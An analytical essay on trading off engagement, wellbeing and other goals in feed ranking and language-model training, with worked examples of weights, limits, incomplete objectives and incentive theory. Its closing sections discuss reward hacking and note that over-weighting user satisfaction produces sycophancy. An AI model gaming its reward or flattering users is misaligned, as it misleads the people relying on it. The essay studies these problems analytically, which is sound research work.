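In September 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a much larger figure. He told an Australian press briefing that engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent when users switch off recommendations, and that satisfaction also drops sharply, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. He had an obvious interest, because the government had just announced rules that would require platforms to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds or risk heavy fines (Reynoso,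 2026, *Australia targets big tech with algorithm opt-out bill*). He was still opposing parts of the rules in late October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

Mosseri's figure may still be right. "As much as" may refer to the largest fall Instagram has seen, and the app has changed since 2020. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives a range of 20 to 50 per cent for the effect of drastic changes on usage and engagement, though those changes include leaving Facebook altogether. But The Next Web points out that Mosseri gave no figure for wellbeing or regret, and that the bill's supporters regard time on the platform as the harm, so the fall he presented as a drawback is what they want the law to achieve. People have to agree which direction counts as better on each goal before anyone can draw a Pareto frontier.

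Even a reliable figure of 50 per cent would not show how much engagement a company must give up to improve wellbeing, because a chronological feed is only one of many options and in some ways a poor one. In the 2020 experiments, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, although it made uncivil posts less common on Facebook. Mosseri says such feeds fill up with posts from brands and publishers, which is plausible, since sorting by time favours whoever posts most. A company can lose a lot of engagement by switching to a bad feed without having tested another change that would help users and lose much less.

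These trials may also miss benefits. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed for every user at once. Engagement fell by 1.5 retweets per user on average, though it rose in a third of the runs, and the debate as a whole became less segregated. The drop in segregation is visible only in the pattern of who interacts with whom across the whole network. Because this is a simulation, it shows only that such a benefit is possible.

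### Weights as exchange rates

On the frontier, someone has to choose between goals, and most systems do it with a weighted sum:

score = *a* × engagement + *b* × wellbeing

Adding one unit of wellbeing raises the score by *b*, and removing one unit of engagement lowers it by *a*, so the system will give up to *b*/*a* units of engagement for one unit of wellbeing. This ratio is the exchange rate between the two goals, and doubling both weights does not change it.

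The rate at which one goal trades against another depends on their units as well as their weights. Suppose engagement is measured in minutes of use per day and has a weight of 1, while wellbeing is scored from 0 to 10 and has a weight of 20. One point of wellbeing is then worth 20 minutes of use. If an engineer starts recording use in hours without changing the weights, one point becomes worth 20 hours.

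Companies can avoid this accident by dividing each metric by its standard deviation (SD), but then the exchange rate between metrics depends on who the users are. If daily use has an SD of 40 minutes and wellbeing an SD of 2 points, equal weights make one point worth 20 minutes. If an influx of very heavy users raises the first SD to 60 minutes, one point becomes worth 30 minutes, even though nobody has changed the weights. Another difficulty is that the steps on wellbeing scales are uneven.

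The weights in Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic are reasonable, but they depend on judgement. Six good qualities, such as compassion and reasoning, get 1/6 each. Insults, threats, identity attacks and general toxicity get −1/8 each, and fearmongering and stereotyping get −1/6 each. Scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation get only −1/18 each, because the three classifiers tended to react to the same posts and full weights would have counted much the same thing three times. Under these weights, a compassion score that is 0.3 higher offsets an insult score that is 0.4 higher, but no experiment produced that rate of 0.75.

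A company can also use different weights for different kinds of post. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, but still counted them for other posts. Two other platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop also ranked political and health content differently from other content. Using different weights makes sense if a comment on a political post is a worse sign of a good conversation than a comment on a holiday photograph.

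The same problem arises in training language models, where a wrong guess is harder to correct. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness. A model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 may not behave as this user intended. If the helpfulness scores of different answers vary from 0 to 10 and the harmlessness scores only from 0 to 1, helpfulness can change the total by 7.5 and harmlessness by 0.25, a ratio of thirty to one.

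The training objective in their framework also subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the original model:

objective = *w*₁ × (average reward 1) + *w*₂ × (average reward 2) − penalty

Doubling both weights would change nothing if there were only the two rewards to compare, but with a fixed penalty it makes the rewards count for more relative to staying close to the original. Kim and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1, so that only the size of the penalty determines how much staying close counts against the rewards.

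Their solution is to train a small set of models and choose among them after seeing the results. The algorithm selects the models so that, for any choice of weights, at least one scores close to the best achievable. A small set can be enough because a model trained for one choice of weights is often nearly the best for many others. In their tests, this method generally left smaller gaps than training the same number of models with evenly spaced or random weights. Even spacing does badly near the extremes. On a grid with steps of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.95 and 0.05 are rounded to 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the influence of the second goal. Developers can then compare how a few models behave, which is much easier than guessing the effect of a weight of 0.75. But the guaranteed upper limit on the size of the set grows exponentially with the number of rewards, so the method is most practical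 when there are few goals or only a few matter much at once.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a company can choose between three policies, which score as follows on engagement and wellbeing:

| Policy | Engagement | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Gripping | 10 | 0 |
| Middling | 4 | 4 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 |

All three are on the frontier. Middling has more wellbeing than Gripping and more engagement than Gentle, so neither dominates it. But no weighted sum will ever choose it. If engagement has weight *w* and wellbeing 1 − *w*, the scores are:

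- Gripping: 10*w*
- Middling: 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4
- Gentle: 10(1 − *w*)

Gripping scores at least 5 when *w* is 0.5 or more, and Gentle scores at least 5 when *w* is 0.5 or less, so one of them always beats Middling's 4. A team that varies the weight will see the system jump from one extreme to the other at 0.5 and may well conclude that no compromise exists.

The company could instead pick the policy with the most engagement among those with a wellbeing score of at least 3. That rules out Gripping, and Middling then beats Gentle on engagement, 4 to 0.

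A weighted sum never selects Middling because it lies below the straight line between the two extremes. If it had scored 6 on both goals, it would lie above the line, and any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

The company can do better than Middling by tossing a coin to choose between Gripping and Gentle. Both goals then average 5, so the mixture dominates Middling. Using Gripping 70 per cent of the time and Gentle 30 per cent raises average engagement to 7 and still satisfies the rule about wellbeing, which averages exactly 3. If only averages matter, then, it does no harm that weighted sums miss policies like Middling, because some mixture of the policies they do select is always at least as good.

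The average is not always enough to judge a policy by. If the coin assigns each user to one policy permanently, half of them will have a wellbeing score of 0. A chatbot that gives excellent advice to half the people in distress and terrible advice to the other half is not an acceptable product, even if its average score is acceptable. If the company requires every user to score at least 3, it has to return to Middling. Mixing is more defensible when each person gets both policies in turn and a good evening really does make up for a bad one.

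Diverse Approval avoids the problem for individual posts. A language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable an average Republican would find it, and again for an average Democrat. The ranker accepted only posts that scored at least 3 on both and, when it inserted posts, favoured those whose lower score was higher. Ranking by the sum of the scores would have placed a post that scored 5 and 2 above one that scored 3 and 3. The purpose was to find posts that both sides would value, and a mix of posts that one side loved and the other disliked would not have achieved that.

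### What a limit costs

A company can set a limit by maximising engagement only so long as wellbeing stays above some level. Limits appeal to people who dislike putting a value on wellbeing, because the rule states no exchange rate between the two goals. The limit still implies a rate, called its *shadow price*, which is the amount of the objective that the company loses for each small unit by which it tightens the limit.

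Suppose the frontier between engagement *E* and wellbeing *W* follows the curve *E* = 100 − *W*². With a limit of *W* ≥ 3, the company chooses *W* = 3 and gets 91 units of engagement. If it raised the limit to 3.1, engagement would fall to about 90.4. It would lose about 0.6 units for a tenth of a unit of wellbeing, so the shadow price is about 6. (The slope of the curve, 2*W*, gives exactly 6 at *W* = 3.)

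A company that used a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on engagement and 6 on wellbeing would maximise 100 − *W*² + 6*W*, which is also greatest at *W* = 3. It would therefore run the same feed as the company that set a limit of 3, though that company may never have worked out the weight its limit implies. A limit of 5 implies a weight of 10, so anyone who argues for 5 over 3 is arguing for a higher weight on wellbeing relative to engagement, whether or not they say so.

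The two methods give different results when the trade-off between engagement and wellbeing changes. Suppose any given level of wellbeing now takes three times as much engagement, so the curve becomes *E* = 100 − 3*W*². The company with the limit stays at *W* = 3, its engagement falls to 73 and its shadow price rises to 18. The company with the weight still gives up at most 6 units of engagement per extra unit of wellbeing, so its wellbeing drops to 1 and its engagement is 97. A limit keeps wellbeing at the chosen level however much engagement that takes, so it is the better choice where falling below that level would be very bad, as with self-harm content shown to teenagers. A weight caps the engagement given up for each extra unit of wellbeing, so it is better where an unexpectedly large loss of engagement would be worse.

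A limit that the system already satisfies has a shadow price of zero and changes nothing. With only a few policies to choose from, engagement falls in jumps as the limit rises. In the example with three policies, the company can raise its limit on wellbeing from 3 to 4 without losing engagement, because Middling already scores 4, but any further increase forces it to switch to Gentle and lose 4 units of engagement at once.

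In practice, people set most limits by judgement. Challenging Stereotypes rejected any post that scored above 0.1 for adult content or 0.66 for outrage-bait, and sorted the rest by how strongly they challenged stereotypes. The team chose the thresholds by looking at posts with different scores and deciding which were suitable. The Diverse Approval team raised the minimum share of political and social posts from 15 to 20 per cent midway through the experiment and lowered it again nine days later.

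A limit on how far wellbeing may fall also requires a measurement precise enough to enforce it. Suppose a company forbids any launch that lowers wellbeing by more than 0.02 SD. Even with thousands of participants, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could not have shown whether its algorithms complied, since a fall of 0.04 SD and a rise of 0.03 SD both fit the data. The burden of proof then matters more than the number in the rule, because nearly every launch will pass if the rule blocks only those with a proven fall, and nearly every launch will fail if the team has to prove there was no such fall.

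### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, a system compares options on the most important goal first and uses the second goal only to break ties. A dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Of the three policies, this rule picks Gentle if wellbeing comes first and Gripping if engagement does.

This amounts to an infinite exchange rate, which in most cases nobody wants. A feed with a wellbeing score of 7.001 and no engagement would beat a feed with a score of 7.000 and a thriving community. When the first goal is a finely measured number, exact ties almost never happen, so the second goal has almost no effect on the choice.

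A more sensible version gives a goal priority only up to a threshold. For example, the system might raise wellbeing to 3 and then maximise engagement. This resembles a strict limit but behaves better when no option reaches the threshold. The system then picks the option that comes closest, whereas a strict limit rules out every option.

Moderation requires a trade-off between deleting harmless posts and leaving harmful ones up, even though it resembles strict priority. Platforms remove posts that break the rules before ranking the rest, and predicted engagement can't bring a removed post back. But classifiers make many of the removal decisions and are sometimes wrong. If a company removes every post with at least an 80 per cent chance of breaking a rule, it will wrongly delete more harmless posts than it would at 95 per cent, but leave fewer harmful ones up. Its choice of threshold therefore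 sets how much weight it gives to each kind of mistake.

### Is one number enough?

Some AI researchers think a single number can, in principle, represent everything a system should care about. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises food needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep rivals away, so one simple reward can require many abilities. Their reward is a scalar, or single number, which they point out can represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

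Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*. They accept that agents may maximise reward but think the reward should be a vector, a list with a separate number for each goal. Weighted sums miss some good compromises, as the Middling policy illustrates. An agent that has learned only the total must also relearn when people's priorities change, whereas one that tracks each goal separately can recalculate. They consider it dangerous to build a powerful system around a single number, because the system will pursue any error in that number without restraint.

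The objection about missed compromises applies to weighted sums but not to scalars in general. A company could give each policy a single score equal to the lower of its two results. Gripping and Gentle would each get 0 and Middling 4, so Middling would win. A single number can even express strict priority if the goals are measured in whole steps. With wellbeing in whole points and engagement between 0 and 100, the score 101 × wellbeing + engagement always puts wellbeing first. This method fails only when wellbeing can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, since any finite weight is then too low for some comparisons. More generally, anyone who can rank a finite list of options from best to worst, with ties allowed, can assign them numbers in that order.

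But a scalar of this kind is harder to use in a system that receives its reward a little at a time. A weighted sum can be split into the share each post contributes, but a rule such as "no user's wellbeing may fall below 3 over the week" cannot, because the value of one more gripping video depends on what the user has already seen. The system therefore has to keep a running record for each goal, which is close to what Vamplew and colleagues asked for. Their point about changing priorities also applies to any formula, since a company that has stored only the total cannot later find out how much of it came from wellbeing.

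An older and deeper objection is that some values have no exchange rate to discover. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that sometimes neither of two options is better than the other, yet they are not equally good. Suppose one feed leaves people calmer and another leaves them better informed, and after careful thought nobody can say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to the calming feed, such as one more relaxed minute a month, would make it the better one. Most people would find that absurd and would still be unable to choose, so the feeds were not equal. A score can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

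Philosophers disagree about what the example shows. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), holds that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), suggests that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. On Broome's view, there may be a range of reasonable exchange rates with blurred edges, and a company could at least rule out rates clearly outside it.

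Economists tend to reply that people who refuse to name a rate end up using several. Suppose a company gives up 10 minutes of use for one point of wellbeing in its video feed but refuses to give up 5 minutes for one point in its news feed. These rates are inconsistent, so the company is not on the frontier. If it reversed both decisions, it would gain 10 minutes and lose a point on video, lose 5 minutes and gain a point on news, and finish with 5 more minutes of use and the same total wellbeing.

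The calculation assumes that a point of wellbeing is the same wherever it occurs. If the video feed's users are mostly teenagers and the news feed's are mostly pensioners, the swap takes wellbeing from one group and gives it to the other, and people who reject a common exchange rate will deny that the total has stayed the same. They can still accept the argument within each group. A company that gave up 10 minutes for a point of teenagers' wellbeing on Monday but refused to give up 5 on Tuesday, with nothing else different, would be wasting the teenagers' time or wellbeing.

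## What happens to a goal that is left out

Weights and limits can settle a trade-off only between goals that the objective includes. Because wellbeing is hard to measure, a company may leave it out and optimise what it can count. According to a short mathematical argument, wellbeing will then fall as far as it can, even if the company expects it to stay roughly where it was.

The argument comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe a person who uses a powerful robot to change the world, but the robot can stand for any optimiser, and their worked example is a social media feed. The argument has four premises:

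1. People value several things. A list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), describes the state of the world, with one number for each goal. *Utility*, written *U*(*s*), is the overall value of that state to the people concerned. It rises whenever one goal improves and the others stay the same.
2. Resources are scarce. Each state has a cost *c*(*s*), and the optimiser can reach only states where *c*(*s*) ≤ 0. Improving any goal raises the cost. Each goal also has a floor, *b*ᵢ, which is its lowest possible value.
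3. The objective names only *J* of the *L* goals, where *J* is smaller than *L*. It rises when any of the named goals improves and ignores the rest.
4. The optimiser keeps going until the objective is as high as it can be.

### Why omitted goals fall to their floors

Theorem 1 describes where the optimiser finishes. If it settles on a final state *s*\*, then every goal *k* that the objective leaves out is at its floor:

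*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ

Suppose that an omitted goal, say diversity, was still above its floor when the optimiser stopped. Lowering diversity slightly would not directly change the objective, because diversity does not appear in it, but it would free resources that the optimiser could use to raise a named goal, say revenue. This would raise the objective, so the optimiser had not reached the maximum and would not have stopped. Diversity therefore falls to its floor simply because it uses resources that could raise the objective.

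A goal that is left out can fall to its minimum without doing any harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a critique of the paper, gives an example with two goals, *x* and *y*, where *x* + *y* can be at most 5 and utility is *x* + 2*y*. An optimiser that maximises *y* alone puts everything into *y*. This also maximises utility, because each unit of *y* adds twice as much utility as the unit of *x* it replaces.

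Theorem 2 identifies when leaving a goal out can do unlimited harm. Take some level of utility *u*, and consider all the affordable states that are at least that good:

{*s* : *c*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

The set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is *compact* if it includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to states that are infeasible or worse than *u*. According to the theorem, these sets are compact for every *u* if and only if the following holds. For any incomplete objective, any omitted goal *k* and any level *u*, however low, there is some *B* such that the optimiser eventually brings utility down to *u* or less if the floor *b*ₖ is below *B*.

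Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. At first it may be well worth giving up a little diversity for more revenue. But each further gain in revenue adds less value relative to the diversity lost, and the optimiser keeps trading diversity for revenue long after the trade has stopped being worthwhile.

Another of Neth's examples shows the effect of the floor. Utility is *x* + *y*, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the objective is *x* alone. If the floor for *y* is 0, *x* and utility both end at 4.25. If the floor is lowered to −100, the optimiser gives up 100 units of *y* to raise *x* by less than a tenth of a unit, to 4.32, and utility drops to about −95.7.

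### A feed with four goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed has four goals: advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), diversity of content (*C*) and community wellbeing (*D*). Utility is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100:

*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each extra point of a goal is harder to gain than the last. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they make *A* + *B* the objective.

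In the paper's example, a feed starts in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and wellbeing, but the paper gives no starting figures. The starting values (1, 2, 6, 7) and the minimum of zero for every goal are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Utility starts at 16, and the squares of the starting values add up to 90, which leaves 10 units of the budget unused.

The optimiser can begin by spending those 10 units and evening out *A* and *B*. That raises *A* and *B* to 2.74 each and utility to 18.48, at no cost to diversity or wellbeing. After that it can raise the objective only by taking attention from *C* and *D*. Suppose it drains them in proportion, so that *C* = 6*k* and *D* = 7*k*, with *k* falling from 1 to 0. Utility is then:

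*U* = √(200 − 170*k*²) + 13*k*

| Stage | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | Objective (*A* + *B*) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Budget fully spent | 2.74 | 2.74 | 6 | 7 | 5.48 | 18.48 |
| Peak of utility | 5.01 | 5.01 | 4.59 | 5.36 | 10.01 | 19.97 |
| *C* and *D* at half their starting values | 6.27 | 6.27 | 3 | 3.5 | 12.55 | 19.05 |
| Utility back at 16 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
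| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At its peak, utility under the incomplete objective comes very close to the best possible value of 20, which is reached with all four goals at 5. Most of the damage comes late. In the last stage, the objective rises by only 1 per cent, from 14.00 to 14.14, while utility falls from 16 to 14.14. A team that tracked only revenue and engagement quality would see steady improvement throughout.

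Choosing a different pair of goals would not help. The four goals enter the formulas in the same way, so any pair finishes at 14.14, including a pair that contains wellbeing.

### How much depends on each premise

Utility in this example finishes 1.86 below where it started, which is bad but not catastrophic. The "arbitrarily bad" outcomes of Theorem 2 need much deeper floors, but even a deep floor would make no difference to this feed. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it, and the optimiser would stop at zero. The premise that every improvement uses up some resource therefore holds for this feed only while all four numbers are above zero.

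Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility with a worst possible value, such as one calculated from answers on a 0–10 scale. Leaving out a goal can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted goal is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that goal at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both hold, Theorem 1 guarantees that the optimiser will end in a worse state than it started in. To apply this condition, people need only say which states are better than others, without putting numbers on them.

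The four-goal feed does not meet this condition, yet it still gets worse. With wellbeing at zero, the other three goals could reach 5.77 each, for a utility of 17.32, which is above the starting 16. The feed ends up lower because the optimiser drives diversity to zero as well. A weaker condition is enough, namely that every state with *all* the omitted goals at their floors is worse than the start. The best such state here has a utility of 14.14, so any feed that starts above 14.14 will get worse. A feed that started at (2, 2, 4, 4), with a utility of 12, would end up better even though its diversity and wellbeing had fallen to zero. Whether optimising an incomplete objective makes things worse therefore depends on how good the starting state is.

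The premise that improving one goal always takes resources from another is doubtful for some goals. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee pointed out that the proofs rely heavily on assumptions of this kind. If people who feel better come back more often, cutting wellbeing will reduce the company's revenue instead of freeing resources to earn more. Moving sensational videos down YouTube's rankings eventually increased viewing, which suggests that some goals do improve together.

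Suppose each point of engagement quality in the feed also brings half a point of wellbeing without using extra resources. The optimiser still puts no resources directly into wellbeing, but with *B* at 7.07, wellbeing comes to 3.54. Utility is then 17.68, which is above the original 16 but well below the best possible utility, now 22.91. A link between goals can limit the harm from leaving one out, but the omitted goal still gets too few resources.

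Real optimisers also stop before they reach the limit. Engineers try a few sets of weights, and training runs end when the budget runs out. The theorems cover only the final state, not how soon a system reaches it. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, called the paper a nice formalisation of several important ideas. But in the discussion of that newsletter issue, he argued that a system that simply maximises a utility function is not a good model of what AI systems will be like by default.

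In the four-goal feed, stopping when the objective reached 10 would give almost the best possible result. Neth recommends a strategy of this sort, called "chill optimization", in which a team pursues the best objective available, stops if things start getting worse, and looks for a better objective before continuing. It is hard to know when to stop, because between the peak in utility and the point where diversity and wellbeing have halved, the objective rises by a quarter and utility drops by less than 5 per cent. If wellbeing responds slowly, or a recession lowers it at the same time, a team could easily stop too late or blame the wrong cause.

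Finally, a system that is not on the Pareto frontier can improve its named goals without hurting the others. The feed gained 2.48 points of utility this way before it lost any diversity or wellbeing. The experiment on X described earlier, in which one new ranking raised time on the site while reducing polarisation, suggests that real feeds also have some of this slack. But the goals conflict once the slack is used up, and the four premises don't guarantee that an optimiser will use it up before it harms the goals left out.

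### Leaving the other goals alone

One of the paper's remedies is to forbid the optimiser to change any goal that the objective leaves out. Every gain in the objective is then a gain in utility, provided the objective weighs the goals it includes correctly. In the feed, diversity stays at 6 and wellbeing at 7, while revenue and engagement quality rise to 2.74 each. Utility ends at 18.48, higher than at the start and much higher than 14.14. It falls short of 20 because the feed began with more diversity and wellbeing than the ideal balance, and the rule prevents the optimiser from trading the excess for revenue and engagement quality.

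The rule is hard to enforce because a company that cannot measure wellbeing cannot easily check that it has stayed the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that protecting a large and unknown set of goals is hard. A second NeurIPS referee thought the rule could be harmful even if it worked. If the height of a growing tree is not among the named goals, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back to hold its height constant. Likewise, if users were becoming happier for reasons unrelated to the feed, a system that held wellbeing constant would have to cancel the improvement. A rule that only forbade a fall in wellbeing would avoid this, but someone would still have to measure wellbeing to apply it.

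### Changing the objective as conditions change

The other remedy is to keep updating the objective so that it names whichever goals matter most at the time. The paper measures this by *sensitivity*, the utility gained from a small improvement in a goal divided by what that improvement costs:

sensitivity of goal *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*c*/∂*s*ᵢ)

In the feed, a small increase in any goal adds the same amount to utility, but the resources it uses are proportional to 2*s*ᵢ. The sensitivity is therefore 1/(2*s*ᵢ), which is highest for the scarcest goal. The starting sensitivities are 0.50 for revenue, 0.25 for engagement quality, 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for wellbeing.

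Theorem 3 assumes that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it cuts an omitted goal only when a named one requires the resources. If the objective names the *J* goals with the highest sensitivities and gives them the same weights as utility does, then any small enough change that raises the objective also raises utility. Without efficiency, the optimiser might destroy a great deal of wellbeing for a tiny gain in revenue, so this result is no longer guaranteed and the safest response is to switch the optimiser off at once.

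By this test, *A* + *B* is the right objective from the start until *A*, *B* and *C* all equal 4.79. At that point the three goals are equally sensitive and utility is 19.95. Beyond it, the theorem cannot guarantee any improvement from an objective that includes only two goals. Problems arise when the system keeps optimising *A* + *B* long afterwards.

Combining the two remedies leads all the way to the best state. In each round, the designers name only the most sensitive goal and the least sensitive one, and the optimiser leaves the others unchanged. This moves attention from where it does the least good to where it does the most. If the optimiser finishes each round before the next begins, the feed reaches 20 in four rounds.

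| Round | Named goals | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 | *A* and *D* | 5.48 | 2 | 6 | 5.48 | 18.95 |
| 2 | *B* and *C* | 5.48 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.90 |
| 3 | *A* and *B* | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.95 |
| 4 | *C* and *D* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The designers have to name wellbeing in two of the four rounds, including the first, so they need to measure it, even though the difficulty of measuring it caused the problem. Neth argues more generally that a company that could measure every goal and knew how much each mattered would hardly need an incomplete objective. The second NeurIPS referee likewise noted that calculating sensitivities requires both the utility function and the cost function, and that anyone who had the utility function could use it as the objective.

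This is a strong objection to the guarantee but a weaker one to the practice, because a company can often tell roughly which goal is falling short without a formula for utility. For example, if a feed is full of adverts and users complain that every post looks the same, the company can see that diversity now matters more than revenue.

The system must also change slowly compared with how often people revise the objective. The theorem's guarantee holds only near the current state, so the feed must stay near that state until the next revision. A platform that can retune its ranking every week but needs six months to learn anything about wellbeing would struggle to use this remedy. Flo, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, noted in a summary of the paper that the frequency of revisions matters even when every change is reversible.

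Including every goal in the objective doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied objectives that rise with every goal people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They proved that at least one such objective leads to the worst point on the Pareto frontier, or to a point negligibly different from it. In the feed, the worst point has 10 of one goal and none of the others. Optimising for 100*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*, which includes all four goals, gives a utility of only 10.30, compared with 14.14 when two of the goals were ignored. Cross and colleagues stress that they proved only that such objectives exist, not that they are likely.

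### Paying people for what can be measured

Economists had already found a similar problem in how employers pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several things and can measure some of them better than others. Their example is teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

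Suppose a school can measure how well a teacher covers basic skills, although the test scores are noisy, and cannot measure the teaching of creative thinking at all. It pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. The best bonus is:

α = (*V*₁ − *V*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

*V*₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and *V*₂ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each kind of work becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much more tiring one kind becomes when the teacher does more of the other. The variable *r* is how strongly the teacher dislikes uncertain pay, and σ² is the amount of noise in the scores.

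The numerator of the formula is the net value to the school of one extra unit of effort on basic skills. The school gains *V*₁, but the extra effort makes it more tiring to teach creative thinking, which the teacher has been doing out of personal motivation. The teacher therefore cuts it back by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units, each worth *V*₂ to the school, so the formula subtracts *V*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. The denominator reduces the bonus further when scores are noisy, because the school has to compensate the teacher for the risk.

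With perfectly accurate scores, σ² is zero and the bottom line is 1. If *V*₁, *V*₂, *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are all 1, the best bonus depends only on how the two tasks interact:

- If they do not affect each other (*C*₁₂ = 0), the bonus is 1, the full value of the work.
- If they compete for effort (*C*₁₂ = 0.5), it falls to 0.5.
- If each makes the other easier (*C*₁₂ = −0.5), it rises to 1.5.

If the tasks compete and creative thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, the formula gives −0.5. A negative bonus would reward the teacher for lowering the scores, so the school should pay no bonus, even though the scores are perfectly accurate. Weak incentives can therefore be the right response when one task can't be measured, however well the other can be. Later work cited in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) also studies how tasks can compete with or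 support each other through the effort they require.

Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled a building contractor whose customer can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and for whom careless work is worthless. They proved that if the contractor can move effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed moves all of it to speed, so a fixed fee is best even for a contractor who does not mind risk. Few jobs are this extreme, but employers seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. Owners of fast-food franchises typically kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit incentives. This fits the idea that strong incentives for current sales would lead managers to neglect the long-term value of the business, though franchise owners and salaried managers may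 differ in other ways too.

A fixed salary works only because the worker has some motivation of their own. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will divide their effort as the employer asks when pay does not favour either task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser has no such motivation. A school can weaken an incentive by cutting a bonus, but a company cannot weaken a feed's optimisation by reducing all its weights in proportion, because halving every weight in a ranking formula leaves the ranking unchanged.

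Lowering the weights on a language model's rewards gives more force to the penalty for straying from the original model. If that model behaved well on the goals nobody measured, the penalty can help preserve that behaviour, much as a teacher's own motivation can sustain the parts of teaching that nobody measures. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that concentrating an AI system on the measurable task may worsen its performance on the unmeasurable one. For example, a designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone on the way.

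Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest ways to protect the unmeasured task without measuring it. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a bonus for the first worker does not draw effort away from the second worker's tasks. It can also restrict competing activities directly. By the same reasoning, a platform might keep its advertising targets away from the team that ranks posts, or turn off notifications at night without first measuring how much they affect wellbeing.

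### Predicting which goals will lose

An AI developer has one advantage over the school, because it can inspect the reward signals it uses. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the multitask model to AI training and derived an index of how far training distorts effort on each goal:

index = λ × (weight in the reward ÷ true importance) + (1 − λ)

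λ is the share of the model's behaviour that depends on the evaluation, and the rest reflects what its designers want. For a goal that the evaluation omits, the index is 1 − λ, the lowest value possible. Suppose λ is 0.6. If the reward weights user satisfaction at twice its true importance, the index for user satisfaction is 1.6. If it weights accuracy at half its true importance, the index for accuracy is 0.7. An omitted goal has an index of 0.4. The model would then put too much effort into pleasing users, which is the pattern behind sycophancy.

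The index is useful for ranking equally important goals by risk, but Wang and Huang also state that a goal with an index above 1 gets more effort than it should. That does not follow when total effort is fixed. Suppose three equally important goals have indices of 5, 1.1 and 0.4, and the quality achieved on each grows with the square root of effort. The goal with an index of 1.1 gets about 5 per cent of the effort, although an ideal division would give it a third.

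Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as models gain more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so if the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the tests cover a shrinking share of possible failures. They argue that one overall score could not cover everything because a single number measures only one dimension. But a single number can respond to every goal, as utility does in the four-goal feed, so an overall score causes this particular problem only if some goals have no influence on it. Wang and Huang accept that an omitted goal suffers less when it tends to improve along with a measured one, though it still gets too little effort unless the two are perfectly correlated.

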